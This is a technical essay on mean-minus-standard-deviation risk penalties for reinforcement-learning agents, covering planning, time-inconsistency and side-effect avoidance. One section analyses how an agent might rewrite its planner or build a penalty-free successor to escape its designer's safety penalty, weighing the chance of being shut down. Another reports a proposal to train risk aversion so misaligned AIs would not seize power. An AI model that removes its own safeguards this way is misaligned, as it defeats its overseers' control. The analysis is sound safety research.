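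These candidates are fixed sequences of actions, so none of them can make the second action depend on the first reward. The planner in *RAPTOR* (Patton, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) also optimises fixed sequences. It draws the random disturbances in advance, simulates a plan under each draw, and computes the sample mean and variance of the return. Because the disturbances stay fixed, it can calculate how a small change in any action would alter both numbers, and adjust the actions to improve the plan. It penalises variance, but taking the square root would give the standard deviation. Patton and colleagues note that committing to a sequence can work badly in very random environments, so they also use the method to train a reactive policy, a neural network that chooses each action after seeing the current state.

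*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that closely resembles J. The agent simulates an action sequence with each of several dynamics models and uses each of several value networks to estimate what follows the last simulated step. This gives one estimate of the return for every pair of dynamics model and value network. The score is the mean of these estimates minus β times their standard error, which is the SD divided by the square root of the number of estimates. With 16 estimates, β = 1 would correspond to an α of 0.25, and the penalty would shrink further if the designer added more models, even if the estimates were just as spread out.

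The agent applies this penalty only when it recomputes plans as training examples for its policy network. It never carries out those plans, so experience can't correct mistakes in them. When it acts, it uses the average without the penalty, and any overoptimism leads to new data. The complete system matched its predecessor's final performance with 57 percent fewer steps in the environment, but that figure also reflects two other changes to the planner. Evers and colleagues describe the penalty as a trade-off whose effect varies by task.

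An optimistic agent, which scores each plan by its most favourable model, does badly when episodes can end early. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) found that such a planner chose plans that failed when the model was slightly wrong, and that scoring plans more conservatively improved both stability and return.

### Following the gradient

An agent can adjust the parameters θ of a policy until J stops rising, instead of searching again at every step. Tamar and colleagues developed this approach in 2012 for a limit on variance and for the Sharpe ratio, and noted that it extends directly to the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

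Let μ and σ be the mean and SD of the return under the current policy. Since σ is the square root of the variance,

∇J = ∇μ − (α / 2σ) · ∇Var(G)

The agent can estimate both gradients from its own episodes. For each episode, let z be the sum of ∇ log π(a|s) over the actions it took, which is the direction in parameter space that would make those actions more likely. Then

∇μ = E[G · z]

∇Var(G) = E[G² · z] − 2μ∇μ

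and substituting these gives

∇J = E[(G − α(G² − 2μG) / 2σ) · z]

The term μ∇μ is a product of two averages, and a single episode can't give an unbiased estimate of it. The agent therefore keeps running estimates of the mean and the variance, m and v, and after each episode makes three updates:

1. m ← m + a · (G − m)
2. v ← v + a · (G² − m² − v), using the old value of m
3. θ ← θ + b · (G − α(G² − 2mG) / 2√v) · z, using the old values of m and v

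The step size b has to shrink faster than a, so that m and v keep up with the changing policy. Tamar and colleagues prove that their versions of this procedure converge to a local optimum.

The bracket in the formula for ∇J is easier to interpret after completing the square. G² − 2μG equals (G − μ)² − μ², and the constant μ² has no effect because z averages zero. Each episode therefore earns a credit of

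G − α(G − μ)² / 2σ

and the agent makes the actions of high-credit episodes more likely. With μ = 7, σ = 3 and α = 1, a return of 8 earns a credit of 7.83 and a return of −2 earns −15.5. A return of 16 earns only 2.5. Credit peaks at σ/α above the mean, so an agent trained this way learns to avoid exceptionally good results. This is the same threshold of 1/α standard deviations at which the rule can start to refuse free tickets.

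Computing the gradient requires dividing by σ, so the variance has to stay above zero during training, even though J itself is well defined for a plan with no variance. Tamar and colleagues kept the variance positive in their experiments by giving every action some minimum probability.

A local optimum can also be the worst policy in a task. Tamar and colleagues describe a task with two steps, each of which offers a choice between +1 and −1. An agent that always chooses −1 has a certain return of −2. If it starts choosing +1 on one step with a small probability p, the mean rises by 2p but the SD rises by 2√(p(1 − p)), which is far larger when p is small. Always choosing −1 is therefore a local optimum for every positive α. At α = 2, an agent that follows the gradient ends up at this policy if its initial chance of choosing +1 on each step is below about 21 percent. An agent that starts from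 even odds finds the best policy, which is to always choose +1.

Tamar and colleagues tested their algorithms, though not on J, in a simple simulated portfolio where an investor could put money into a safe asset or a riskier one that took time to mature. The policy trained to maximize average reward made more money but took more risk than the one trained with a variance cap. The policy trained to maximize the Sharpe ratio almost never bought the risky asset.

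### Penalising each step

An agent can avoid most of these complications by subtracting the penalty at every step. If σ(s, a) is the SD the agent assigns to the reward for action a in state s, it plans with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − α · σ(s, a)

This is an ordinary reward function, so dynamic programming works again. The agent is now solving a different problem, though, because the sum of the step SDs is usually larger than the SD of the total. For two steps, the square of the sum exceeds the variance of the total by 2σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ), which is zero only if the errors are perfectly correlated or one of the steps has none. Over 100 steps with an SD of 1 each, the difference can be very large:

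| Errors across the 100 steps | SD of the total | Sum of step SDs |
|---|---|---|
| identical at every step | 100 | 100 |
| independent | 10 | 100 |
| cancelling in pairs | 0 | 100 |

Penalizing the standard deviation (SD) of each step separately, instead of the SD of the total return, can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose two routes have the same expected return. One has 16 steps with independent errors, each with an SD of 1, and the other has a single gamble with an SD of 6. The SDs of the total returns are 4 and 6, so an agent following the mean-minus-SD rule takes the first route. The per-step penalties add up to 16α and 6α, so an agent using them takes the second.

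When the agent is uncertain about the reward, the per-step penalty is sometimes exactly right. If a robot is unsure how much its owner minds damage to flower beds, its estimate is off by the same amount for every bed, so driving over five beds has five times the SD of driving over one. If it drives over one flower bed and one vegetable patch, and its doubts about them are unrelated, the sum of the two SDs is again larger than the SD of the total.

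Adding up variances instead of SDs has the opposite problem, because the sum can be far too small. For a task of T steps without discounting, Cacciamani and colleagues prove that the variance of the return is at most T times the sum of the step variances. In the top row of the table, the step variances add up to 100, but the variance of the total is 10,000, the largest value the bound allows.

A penalty on the uncertainty of each reward can also miss variation entirely. On the muddy route, each state has a fixed reward, so σ(s, a) is zero throughout. All the variation in the return comes from uncertainty about whether the robot will reach the charger.

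Many planners penalise uncertainty about the next state. Radic Webster and Flach's planner penalises the variance of the predicted states across simulated runs, averaged over the steps of the plan and scaled by its usual size at each step. They trained the models to balance a pole on a cart, after removing all data in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to one side. With the penalty, the agent spent less time in the region without data, but it also earned less reward. This is evidence that a per-step penalty can keep an agent near familiar states. However, the penalty also counts against plans that pass through unpredictable states when the uncertainty doesn't affect the return.

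### A case with an exact solution

The problem becomes tractable if the agent knows the dynamics, is uncertain only about the reward, and penalises only its uncertainty about the expected return. As before, let the reward be a weighted sum of features with unknown weights w. The agent's posterior for w has mean m and covariance matrix S.

Let x(s, a) be a policy's discounted visit count for action a in state s. Adding up the features of every state and action, each multiplied by its visit count, gives the policy's expected feature totals f. If the true weights are w, the expected return is w·f. Over the posterior, this quantity has mean m·f, and its variance is

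E[((w − m)·f)²] = f′Sf

where f′ is f written as a row. The agent's score is therefore

J = m·f − α√(f′Sf)

The possible visit counts are the non-negative numbers that satisfy one linear equation for each state:

Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′)

The left-hand side counts the visits to s. The right-hand side adds the probability of starting in s to the discounted visits that arrive through transitions. The feature totals f are linear in the visit counts x, and so is m·f. The square root is the length of the vector S^(1/2)f, and the length of an average of two vectors is never more than the average of their lengths, so the square root is convex in x. J subtracts a multiple of it from m·f, so J is concave in x and every local maximum is a global maximum.

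To find the best visit counts, the agent maximises m·f − αt, subject to the linear equations and the condition that the length of S^(1/2)f is at most t. This is a second-order cone program, which commercial software solves efficiently. The agent's policy is then to choose action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

This formulation goes back to Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. They wanted the policy with the highest guaranteed expected return, where the guarantee could fail with probability ε. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, write out the result for normally distributed rewards, which is J with α set to the matching normal quantile. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) notes that the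 result extends to all elliptically symmetric distributions, which include the normal.

The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that the percentile problem is NP-hard for general reward distributions. The mean-minus-SD rule avoids this difficulty because J depends only on m and S. A designer whose posterior isn't normal can still solve the cone program, but can no longer interpret α as a particular failure probability. Ruan and colleagues add that an agent can allow for errors in the reward distribution by solving the same kind of problem at an adjusted risk level. They also give an algorithm that solves large problems faster than a standard commercial solver.

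The exact solution no longer applies when the dynamics are unknown, because the feature totals then vary across hypotheses too. Delage and Mannor's percentile problem is NP-hard in general in this case, so they optimise an approximation to the expected return that becomes accurate once the agent has observed every action often enough. This approximation isn't concave, but general-purpose search has found useful policies with it.

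### When mixing plans is a hedge

The cone program often recommends a randomised policy. Suppose the fork has two short routes, one across clover and one across moss. The robot's doubts about the two are independent, and each route has a mean of 7 and an SD of 4, all of it from doubt about the reward. The long route still returns 6. At α = 0.3 the robot's options compare as follows:

| Plan | Mean | SD of the expected return | J | SD of the realised return | J |
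|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Clover | 7 | 4 | 5.8 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Moss | 7 | 4 | 5.8 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Coin flip between clover and moss | 7 | 2.83 | 6.15 | 4 | 5.8 |

If the robot penalises only doubt about its expected return, it flips the coin, although it would reject either short route on its own. The feature totals of the coin flip are half a crossing of each terrain, and an error about clover is unlikely to coincide with an equally bad error about moss, so the variance from doubt falls from 16 to 8. The other 8 is now due to chance, because the return depends on how the coin lands, and this version of the rule doesn't penalise chance.

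Choosing between the terrains by coin flip does hedge the risk for a robot that makes the trip hundreds of times. It crosses each terrain about half the time, so its average return is less exposed to a mistake about either one. On a single trip, the robot crosses only one terrain, and the coin flip doesn't make a bad outcome any less likely. Requiring a deterministic policy rules out such coin flips, but it also makes the set of possible visit counts non-convex. Ruan and colleagues formulate the deterministic version of their model as a mixed-integer cone program, which is generally much harder to solve.

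A plan can also hedge without randomizing. If every short route has to cross two unfamiliar cells, a route with one cell of clover and one of moss has an SD of 5.7, compared with 8 for a route with two cells of clover. This reduction applies to each trip, so it counts under both versions of the rule.

Choosing randomly between plans never scores higher than the best of those plans when the SD is measured on the realised return. The mixture's expected return is the weighted average of the plans' expected returns, but its SD is at least the weighted average of their SDs, as in the coin flip for the jackpot ticket.

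This depends on the rule penalising SD. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that randomising can help under a cap on variance, even when the variance is that of the realised return. Suppose an agent may not exceed a variance of 0.5, and can choose between a certain reward of 0 and an action whose reward has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Without randomising, it has to take the 0. Choosing the second action 29 percent of the time raises its mean to 0.29 and keeps it within the cap. At α = 0.5, the same mixture has a J of −0.06, which is worse than either action alone.

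## Repeated choices, replanning and commitment

A bet wins 1 point with probability 0.6 and loses 1 point otherwise. Its mean is 0.2 and its SD is about 0.98, so an agent with α = 1 scores it at −0.78 and refuses it. A policy of making 100 independent bets of this kind has a mean of 20 and an SD of 9.8, so the same agent scores it at 10.2 and accepts it. The agent's α and its beliefs about each bet are the same in both cases, and only the number of bets it decides on at once differs.

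(A forum comment that uses this example gives the SD of the 100 bets as about 5. That is roughly the SD of the number of wins, which is 4.9. Each win in place of a loss changes the total by 2 points, so the SD of the total is twice as large.)

For n independent bets with mean m and SD s, the score is nm − αs√n. This is positive when

n > (αs/m)²

which is 24 bets at α = 1 and 96 at α = 2. If the agent has to fix the number of bets in advance, it will want either none of them or as many as it can get, because each extra bet adds the same amount to the mean but less and less to the SD.

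Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, proves a more general result. It applies to any agent that never values a gamble above its mean, and that values a gamble at close to its mean when the SD is small enough relative to the mean. The mean-minus-SD rule meets both conditions. If such an agent faces enough independent bets, with means above a fixed positive number and SDs below a fixed limit, it must accept bets that carry nearly all of the total mean on offer. Armstrong concludes that someone who rejects the independence axiom but expects to meet many modest gambles should still mostly maximise expected utility. The proof assumes that the agent scores the bets as a package. An agent that scores each bet separately can refuse all of them, however many there are.

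A variance penalty doesn't weaken with repetition, and neither does entropic risk, which scores several independent bets as the sum of their individual scores. An agent that maximises entropic risk refuses this bet once θ exceeds about 0.41, however many times the bet is repeated. The SD rule is arguably more sensible here, since the chance of losing money over the 100 bets is only 1.7 percent.

### Doubt that repetition doesn't dilute

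A mistaken belief about the reward doesn't cancel out over many steps the way bad luck does. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its owner likes hedges cut short. Each hedge it cuts is worth 1 point if the owner does and −1 if not. Cutting one hedge has the same mean and SD as the bet, but cutting 100 of them returns either 100 or −100.

| Number | Mean | SD, independent bets | Score at α = 1 | SD, hedges | Score at α = 1 |
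|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | −0.78 | 0.98 | −0.78 |
| 24 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 | 23.5 | −18.7 |
| 100 | 20 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 98 | −78 |

The score for 100 hedges is exactly 100 times the score for one, so the robot leaves them alone however many there are.

A little shared error is enough to change whether a series of bets is acceptable. If every pair of bets has correlation ρ, the SD of the total is s√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). At α = 1, a correlation of 0.02 raises the break-even point from 24 bets to about 45. At a correlation of 1/24, or about 0.04, no number of bets is acceptable.

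When a task contains both chance and shared doubt, chance matters less as the task gets longer. If each step has an SD of c from chance and d from shared doubt, the SD of the total over n steps is √(nc² + n²d²), which is close to nd when n is large. A designer who is mainly worried about a flawed reward therefore has a reason to make the agent score long policies rather than single steps. But the agent must keep to one hypothesis throughout each simulated run, or it will calculate an SD of 9.8 for the hedges and cut them all.

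Unlike repetition, feedback helps. If the owner will look at the first hedge and say whether to go on, the robot can plan to cut one hedge and continue only if the owner approves. Its return is then 100 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, which gives a mean of 59.6, an SD of 49.5 and a score of 10.1.

### Many copies of one agent

A designer who writes one program for thousands of machines settles thousands of choices at once, even if each machine makes only one. Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that this affects how cautious the machines should be.

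In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to either of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number of lives saved is higher at the second, 1.5 rather than 1, but Thoma thinks that many people would choose the first and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral.

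Suppose someone has to settle 100 independent choices of this kind with one rule. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5 percent chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma finds it unreasonable to insist on the safe option here.

The other example is a self-driving car approaching someone stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 percent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average. Changing lanes kills 200 on average, with about a 0.7 percent chance of more than 250 deaths.

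With lives as the units of return, the mean-minus-SD rule reproduces this shift. The agent prefers the option with the lower SD only when α is above these values:

| Choice | One case | All cases together |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue centre (100 cases) | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| Changing lanes (100,000 cases) | 0.12 | 37 |

Thoma concludes that the right attitude to risk depends on whom the machine acts for. If it acts for an individual user, it should sometimes be risk-averse, as that user might be. If it acts for a designer or regulator who controls many machines, it should be risk-neutral in each choice. However, a fleet of risk-averse cars will almost certainly kill more people in total than a risk-neutral fleet, while risk-neutral machines will sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone for certain. A cautious user gains nothing from that risk neutrality, because other machines' gambles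 don't improve the odds in that user's own case.

The argument for risk neutrality assumes that the cases are independent, as Thoma states. Copies of one program share training data, a reward function and blind spots, so their outcomes may be correlated. Suppose the 50 percent chance of success at the second accident comes from doubt about the software's estimate of how long victims survive. If the estimate is right, the team saves three people every time, and if it is wrong, the team always arrives too late. The 100 centres then save either 300 people or nobody, with a mean of 150 and an SD of 150, and the switching point returns to α = 0.33. Weaker correlation also matters. At α = 1, ten independent cases are enough to favour the second accident, but if the outcomes have a correlation of 1/9 or more, no number of cases is enough.

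Thoma's argument therefore gives the designer of a large fleet a good reason to ignore chance, but not to ignore doubts that all the fleet's members share. A designer who accepts the argument could use the split rule and lower α_c, the weight on chance, without changing α_d, the weight on doubt.

### Plans that the agent abandons

Replanning also changes how much an agent decides at once, because only the remaining steps enter the new score. In the following game, a fair coin either ends play with a return of 0 or leads to a choice. The agent can then take a sure 10 or accept a gamble that pays 4 or 20 with equal probability. At α = 0.28 its scores are:

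| When the agent calculates | Option | Mean | SD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coin lands | take the sure 10 | 5 | 5 | 3.60 |
| Before the coin lands | gamble | 6 | 8.25 | 3.69 |
| On reaching the choice | take the sure 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| On reaching the choice | gamble | 12 | 8 | 9.76 |

The agent initially plans to gamble, but when it reaches the choice, it takes the sure 10. It has learned nothing surprising, since its plan already covered this situation.

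Before the coin lands, the return already has an SD of 5 because the game might end at 0. The gamble raises this SD by only 3.25 while adding 1 to the mean, so it is worth taking if α is below 0.31. On arrival, the SD without the gamble is zero, so the gamble adds the full 8 while raising the mean by 2, and it is worth taking only if α is below 0.25. An agent with α between 0.25 and 0.31 therefore plans to gamble before the coin lands but declines on arrival.

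Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent. *Kyle meets time-inconsistency* (2026), which studies an informed trader who dislikes variance in wealth, defines the problem as a strategy no longer being attractive at a later time. Time-inconsistency is also why ordinary dynamic programming fails under these rules.

An agent that commits chooses a policy at the start and follows it even when a new calculation would favour another. An agent that replans stepwise scores its remaining options again at every step and takes the best first action. Running the cross-entropy method afresh in each state is an example. A more sophisticated replanner predicts its own later choices. In *Multiperiod Mean-Standard-Deviation Time Consistent Portfolio Selection*, Bannister, Goldys and colleagues trace this idea to Robert Strotz, who argued in the 1950s that investors should choose only among strategies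 they will actually follow.

The 100 bets show how differently these agents can behave. Suppose that α = 1 and that, at each point, the agent considers either taking all the remaining bets or stopping.

- The committed agent takes all 100 bets, for a score of 10.2.
- The simple replanner starts betting, but stops when only 24 bets remain, because their score has fallen to zero. Seen from the start, its 76 bets score 6.7.
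- The sophisticated replanner knows that it would refuse the last bet on its own. The second-to-last bet is then effectively the last, so it would refuse that too. The same reasoning runs back to the first bet, and it never starts.

Kronborg and Steffensen found in *Inconsistent Investment and Consumption Problems* (2015) that in a standard market with continuous trading, a mean-minus-SD investor who can't commit takes no risk. This is because the SD grows with the square root of the length of the period. If a period is half as long, the expected gain is half as large, but the SD falls by only 29 percent. Over short enough periods, the penalty outweighs the gain for any positive α. Bannister and colleagues note that when trading happens at fixed intervals instead, the investor puts as much as possible into the risky asset if its reward is high enough, and otherwise holds only the safe one.

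*Time-Consistent Asset Allocation for Risk Measures in a Lévy Market* (2023) compares investors who commit to a plan with investors who predict their own later choices. Under a variance penalty, the investors who predicted their later choices invested more conservatively, though the difference was small over short horizons. Under a penalty based on a quantile of losses, they took noticeably more risk over short horizons, so replanning doesn't always make an agent more cautious.

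Replanning can also keep an agent from wasting reward. In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's example of the extra point, a committed agent with α = 2 turns the point down after an early reward of 1 to keep its total certain, whereas a replanning agent takes it.

Bannister and colleagues restore consistency by changing the objective. Their investor calculates a mean-minus-SD score for wealth at the end of each period, as seen from the start of that period, and maximises the expected sum of these scores. The best plan for later periods is then still the best when those periods arrive. In the coin game, an agent with this objective would plan to take the sure 10 and then take it, but it would no longer maximise J for the whole task. Penalising the SD of each step's reward also keeps plans consistent, and with α = 1 it leads the agent to refuse all 100 bets.

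### Reasons for the agent to bind itself

Before the coin lands in the coin game, the agent scores gambling 0.09 higher than taking the sure 10. It would therefore sacrifice up to 0.09 points for something that forced it to gamble later. *Dynamic Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimisation* (2019) gives the example of a covenant with creditors that stops an investor from deviating from the original plan. A software agent might instead rewrite its own planner, or build a successor to carry out the plan.

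An agent that is cautious about single actions can have a reason to create a successor that isn't, because choosing a successor is like choosing a whole policy. Suppose an agent with α = 1 scores bets one at a time and expects to meet 100 of them. If it hands them to a copy of itself, the copy will refuse them all and score 0. A risk-neutral successor would take all 100, which the agent scores at 10.2. A designer who relies on the penalty for safety therefore has to worry that the agent will remove it.

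An agent that doesn't commit to its plan can lose money to someone who knows how it replans. Suppose it holds a contract that pays 10 if a coin goes its way. Before the coin lands, it will pay 0.05 to replace the 10 with the gamble. If the coin then goes its way, it will pay another 0.2 to change back, because it prefers a sure 9.8 to the gamble, which it values at 9.76. Compared with not trading, it loses 0.25 if the coin goes its way and 0.05 if it doesn't.

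One objection is that binding is risky. In the coin game, a 1.7 percent chance that the modification fails and leaves the agent with nothing would cancel the whole benefit. People might also shut down an agent that they catch rewriting itself, and a risk-averse agent would count that possibility against the plan. These risks deter the agent less when the benefit of binding is larger, as it is with the 100 bets.

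Another objection is that the agent could keep to its plan without modifying anything. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that agents can give up independence without becoming exploitable, and that the most reflectively stable agents, those with no reason to change how they decide, may violate it. The paper draws on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in. In the coin game, such an agent gambles when it reaches the choice, even though the gamble now scores less than the sure 10. It does so only because the coin could have ended the game, which can no longer happen. Someone who thinks a choice should depend only on what can still happen will reject this. In any case, a planner that recalculates its score at every step won't keep to a plan unless the designer builds it to.

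The argument about successors is also much weaker when the caution comes from shared doubt. Cutting 100 hedges then scores 100 times as much as cutting one, so the robot gains nothing by building a successor that would cut them all. The robot can still have a reason to bind itself, because the coin game causes the same reversal if the gamble between 4 and 20 represents uncertainty about the reward.

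### Risk aversion over resources

Aversion to spread in reward is different from aversion to risk in the money or computing power that an AI holds. The research organisation Forethought wants developers to train the second kind into their systems. Its *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives the example of an AI that prefers $40 for sure to an even chance of $100 or nothing. It recommends exponential utility, which underlies entropic risk, so that neither repeated choices nor replanning gives the AI a reason to abandon its caution. With a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, an AI with the wrong goals would prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of controlling the universe, so people could pay it a small wage not to rebel. The main objection is that developers can train this preference only on small gambles, and it may not carry over to a real opportunity to seize power. Forethought accepts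 that this concern is serious, but reports early experiments in which language models learned risk aversion at low stakes and it carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones.

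## Side effects: when the penalty keeps an agent away from harm

Doubt about the reward doesn't average out over many steps or many machines, so it is the kind of doubt that a safety penalty can most usefully work on. Whether the penalty prevents a particular side effect depends on a chain of four steps:

1. The designer writes a proxy reward without thinking about some effect, such as driving over lava.
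2. The agent treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward, and finds several rewards that fit the evidence.
3. Those rewards disagree about the value of the effect.
4. A plan that causes the effect has a different return under each of them, so its SD is higher than that of a plan that avoids the effect.

At the fork with unfamiliar terrain, the short route returns 8 + u and the long route returns 6. If u has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the short route scores 8 − ασ, and the robot takes the long route when ασ exceeds 2.

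Every step can fail. First, the designer may have got the effect wrong instead of overlooking it. If the robot drove over a flower bed in every test run and the designer never noticed, an agent that assumes its proxy worked well in testing will conclude that driving over flower beds is fine. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, make this objection to methods that infer the true reward from the proxy. They add that penalising risk keeps an agent out of states with low reward, but doesn't stop it from doing damage that its reward leaves out.

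The agent may also lack any hypothesis close to the truth. If a robot sees terrain only as red, green and blue values and considers only rewards that are linear in those values, probably no reward it considers both penalises lava and gets everything else right.

Even with suitable hypotheses, the agent may be too sure that the effect is unimportant. If it believes u is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, σ is about 0.06 and the robot won't go around until α reaches about 35.

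Uncertainty about the value of a side effect doesn't always raise the SD of the plan that causes it. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, arrival is worth 15 and touching lava is worth −5. Under the second, each is worth 5. Arriving through the lava is then worth 10 under both hypotheses, with an SD of 0, while arriving without touching lava is worth 15 or 5, with an SD of 5. Both plans have a mean of 10, so the mean-minus-SD rule selects the route through the lava.

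### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested most of this chain in 2017. Their method, inverse reward design, treats the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, which the agent should interpret in the light of the environment she had in mind. They assume that a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it produces good behaviour, by her true reward, in the training environment. Bayes' theorem then gives the agent's posterior for the true weights w:

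P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the agent's prior. The vector φ̃ lists the feature totals that an agent optimising the proxy would collect in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every other proxy she might have written. Because of the division by Z(w), a hypothesis w becomes more probable only if the behaviour the designer chose scores higher under it than the alternatives do, and high scores for all behaviour don't help.

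On a training map without lava, no proxy can lead the robot into lava, so the lava entry is zero in every list of feature totals. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the agent stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start, however much it learns about grass and dirt. A plan that crosses three lava cells then has an SD of at least three times the prior SD of the lava weight.

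Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all possible trajectories, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward from observed behaviour. In effect, the agent computes how it would have behaved in training under the proxy, treats that behaviour as if it had been demonstrated β times, and infers which rewards would explain the demonstrations.

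To use the posterior, the agent needs a cautious planner. The researchers wanted to penalise trajectories whose value varied widely across hypotheses, but for simplicity they used a worst-case rule instead of a standard deviation. The agent draws a sample of weight vectors and picks the trajectory that does best under the least favourable one:

maximise over trajectories ξ: min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ)

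They also tried taking the minimum separately at each time step, which is more pessimistic because a different sampled vector can be the worst one at each step. This version was much more robust, and the researchers suspect this is because the sample is limited. When the minimum covers the whole trajectory, a single sampled vector has to assign low reward to every type of terrain, whereas the stepwise version only needs some vector that assigns low reward to each type.

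The method was tested in a gridworld called Lavaland, where the robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off grass and out of lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The measure was the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the side-effect condition, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. A robot that optimized the proxy reward as written might drive through the lava. Inverse reward design left the lava weight uncertain because there was no evidence about it, so a robot using that method went around.

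The reward-hacking condition gave the robot two terrain sensors that always agreed in training. In testing, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. Suppose the true reward gives weights a and b to the two sensors' target readings. Those readings always occurred together in training, so the evidence constrains only the sum a + b. A real target sets off both sensors, so its reward is a + b under every hypothesis that fits the evidence. Lava sets off only one, so its reward depends on how the sum is split between a and b. A cautious robot therefore heads for the real target. The mean-minus-SD rule favours the same choice, because the real target's reward has the lower SD.

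Two harder conditions removed the convenient features. For each cell, the robot received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and the designer forgot that lava might exist. In one condition, she fitted a reward directly to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. In the other, she trained a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target, and assigned rewards to its output.

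Inverse reward design avoided lava reliably in the two simple conditions and did about as well with a reward fitted to raw numbers. All methods did worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as a target. The agent then had to work out from already classified terrain which labels it couldn't trust. The 2017 experiment is good evidence that the chain can work when the agent keeps enough information to recognise something as new, and that it weakens when earlier processing discards that information.

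The test was also favourable, because the only new terrain was harmful and the measure counted only lava. A robot that refused to enter any unfamiliar cell would have had a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids unknown lava also avoids an unknown pot of gold. The mean-minus-SD rule has the same problem. If neither lava nor gold appeared in training and the prior treats them alike, their posteriors are identical, so crossing either has the same mean and SD, and no value of α can separate them. The researchers expect that the agent will have to ask its designer follow-up questions.

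### Later tests with learned rewards

The details of an experiment on a simulated ground robot suggest that it does not add support for cautious planning, although it appears to. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) had a person drive the robot around a mud-free part of a virtual village, almost entirely on asphalt. The robot then had to cross areas that contained mud. In two of three test scenarios it avoided the mud completely, while a robot with a standard learned reward spent 17 and 90 percent of its time there. In one of these two scenarios, the cautious robot's path was 436 units long instead of 267.

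The method measures uncertainty about each terrain's reward weight by its entropy, which is 1 if every weight is equally likely and 0 if one weight is certain. If the entropy reaches a threshold of 0.99, the robot assigns that terrain the lowest possible weight. Otherwise it uses the mean. The entropy for mud was 0.981 with one prior and 0.797 with the other, so the rule for uncertain terrain never applied. The robot avoided mud because mud's mean weight was negative. The possible weights were −2, −1, 0 and 1, which average −0.5, while the standard method left mud at its starting value of zero. A risk-neutral planner with a pessimistic prior would also have avoided mud.

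When Ellis and colleagues considered a threshold of 0.95 with the less informative prior, mud and grass both received the lowest weight. The demonstrator had avoided grass, so the robot had little evidence about it. The robot could not tell from its uncertainty alone whether people avoided a terrain or had never encountered it.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example of the mean-minus-SD rule. The agent knows the reward of every tile in a grid except one, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and an SD of 10. After seeing one expert demonstration, an agent that maximises the mean takes a shortcut across the unknown tile, while one that maximises the mean minus twice the SD goes around it.

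They also tested caution where unfamiliar states were not systematically bad. They generated 100 random gridworlds, showed the agent five short demonstrations in each, and compared policies that maximised the mean return with policies that maximised the average return over the worst 10 percent of the posterior. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100, caution lowered the true return of their method from 70.8 to 66.9. With a slower method that samples from the exact posterior, caution made almost no difference (75.4 against 75.8).

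An older approximate method produced 90 percent intervals that contained the true reward in only about 52 percent of states. Its policy for maximizing mean return scored −22.2, worse than acting at random, while its cautious policy scored 36.7. Caution can evidently help an agent with a poor posterior, although a better posterior helped far more in this case.

### Rewards need a reference point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their worst-case planner was sensitive to the zero point of the features, which should be irrelevant. A designer could describe a cell by how much grass it contains or by how much more grass it contains than an average cell. An agent that maximises expected return ranks plans the same way under both descriptions, because switching between them changes every plan's expected return by the same amount.

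Suppose a cautious agent is choosing between actions 1 and 2, and the designer shifts the features so that action 2's are all zero. Action 2 is then worth exactly 0 under every hypothesis. Action 1 has a negative worst-case value unless it is at least as good as action 2 under every hypothesis, so the agent nearly always picks action 2. If the designer instead shifts the features so that action 1's are all zero, the agent nearly always picks action 1.

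The mean-minus-SD rule has the same weakness. Shifting the features by c adds the same amount, w·c, to every plan's return, but the agent doesn't know w, so the amount is uncertain. It can therefore raise one plan's SD and lower another's, which can change how the rule ranks them. Adding a known constant to every return would leave the ranking unchanged.

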